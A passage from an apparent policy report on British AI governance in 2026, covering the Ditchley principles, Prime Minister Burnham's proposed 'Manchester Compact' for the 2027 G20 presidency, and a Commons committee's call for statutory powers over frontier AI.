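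Ditchley was a natural choice of organiser. Its Oxfordshire house had hosted the scientists' dialogue on AI safety two weeks before Bletchley, and the foundation held its own conference on AI and national security less than three weeks after the Paris summit. The conference programme, Ditchley Foundation's *Artificial intelligence and national security in 2025* (2025), sets out a non-attribution rule much like Wilton Park's. Unlike Wilton Park, which is legally part of the Foreign Office, Ditchley is a charity. Companies negotiating with several governments may prefer a host that isn't part of one of them, although Narayan's presence shows that the British government was still involved.

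On 4 December, at Buckingham Palace, Ditchley published the participants' work as ten principles, which it had developed with Nvidia, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and others. They describe AI as an essential engine of progress, and prudence at the frontier as common sense. They call for AI to be safe, honest and transparent by design, and for people to share its benefits and burdens fairly. They also mention "potential existential risks" and require humans to stay in control (quoted in ABC News, *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*, 2026).

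The leading companies' endorsement of such language matters, but the principles commit them to little that an outsider could check. Ditchley did not intend them to prescribe a system of regulation, according to The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026). Hassabis praised the initiative for looking "beyond regulation". The scientists who met at Ditchley in 2023 had been much more specific, asking developers to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety. Unlike that request, the 2026 text needed the companies' agreement, and companies will seldom help to write rules that would cost them so much.

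### The plan for the G20

The British government wants to use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to secure a firmer global deal on AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reported on 22 September that Prime Minister Andy Burnham had set out the idea and was presenting Britain as an honest broker.

On 30 November he gave more detail to the Liaison Committee, which is made up of the chairs of House of Commons committees. He wants leaders to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, named after the city that will host their summit in November 2027. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) gives four guardrails as the starting point:

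- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, and developers keep it away from people who would misuse it.

Burnham was responding partly to a letter from the AI Security Institute. Its staff stressed that they were uncertain, but believed AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. He was especially worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI without human involvement. This is much closer to the concerns raised at Bletchley than anything Wilton Park has published on AI. According to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), Burnham said the independent experts might even work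 inside the laboratories. He also mentioned the King's meetings and the work at Ditchley.

Liam Byrne, who questioned Burnham, chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which had published *Guardrails for growth* (2026) twelve days earlier. Byrne thinks Burnham's principles echo the committee's, and on incident reporting and independent checks they do. But the MPs want British law to go further. They point out that the AI Security Institute depends on voluntary cooperation, so it has no guarantee of seeing a model before release or of a company acting when the two disagree about safety. They list ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of a legal power to demand access to models and the lack of a power to restrict or stop their deployment. None of Burnham's four guardrails would clearly provide the power to restrict or stop deployment.

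The government intends to seek international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). There is a case for this order, since most of the leading developers are American or Chinese and, as the committee notes, outside Britain's jurisdiction. But if the talks fail, Britain would have neither an agreement nor a law. The committee wants to pursue both at once, and it has asked for evidence on how Britain could secure a global convention on AI safety in 2027. A convention is normally a treaty, while "compact" usually means a political agreement, which would give the new text much the same legal standing as the Bletchley Declaration.

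Getting the necessary countries to agree would be harder. Britain needs both the United States and China, as Krasodomski (2026) argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, written for Chatham House, the London foreign policy institute. Both belong to the G20, which is an advantage, but the G20 works by consensus, so either could block a text or insist on weakening it. Britain also cannot choose the G20's participants as it chose Bletchley's. The United States refused to sign the Paris text, which is a warning, although that text covered different subjects.

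The government has not named a host for the talks before Manchester. The MP Victoria Collins asked which aspects of AI security Britain would put first. Chris Elmore, answering for the Foreign Office on 27 November, promised full details of Britain's G20 priorities only after the handover summit in Miami. The AI Security Institute is due to publish proposals for international standards before then.
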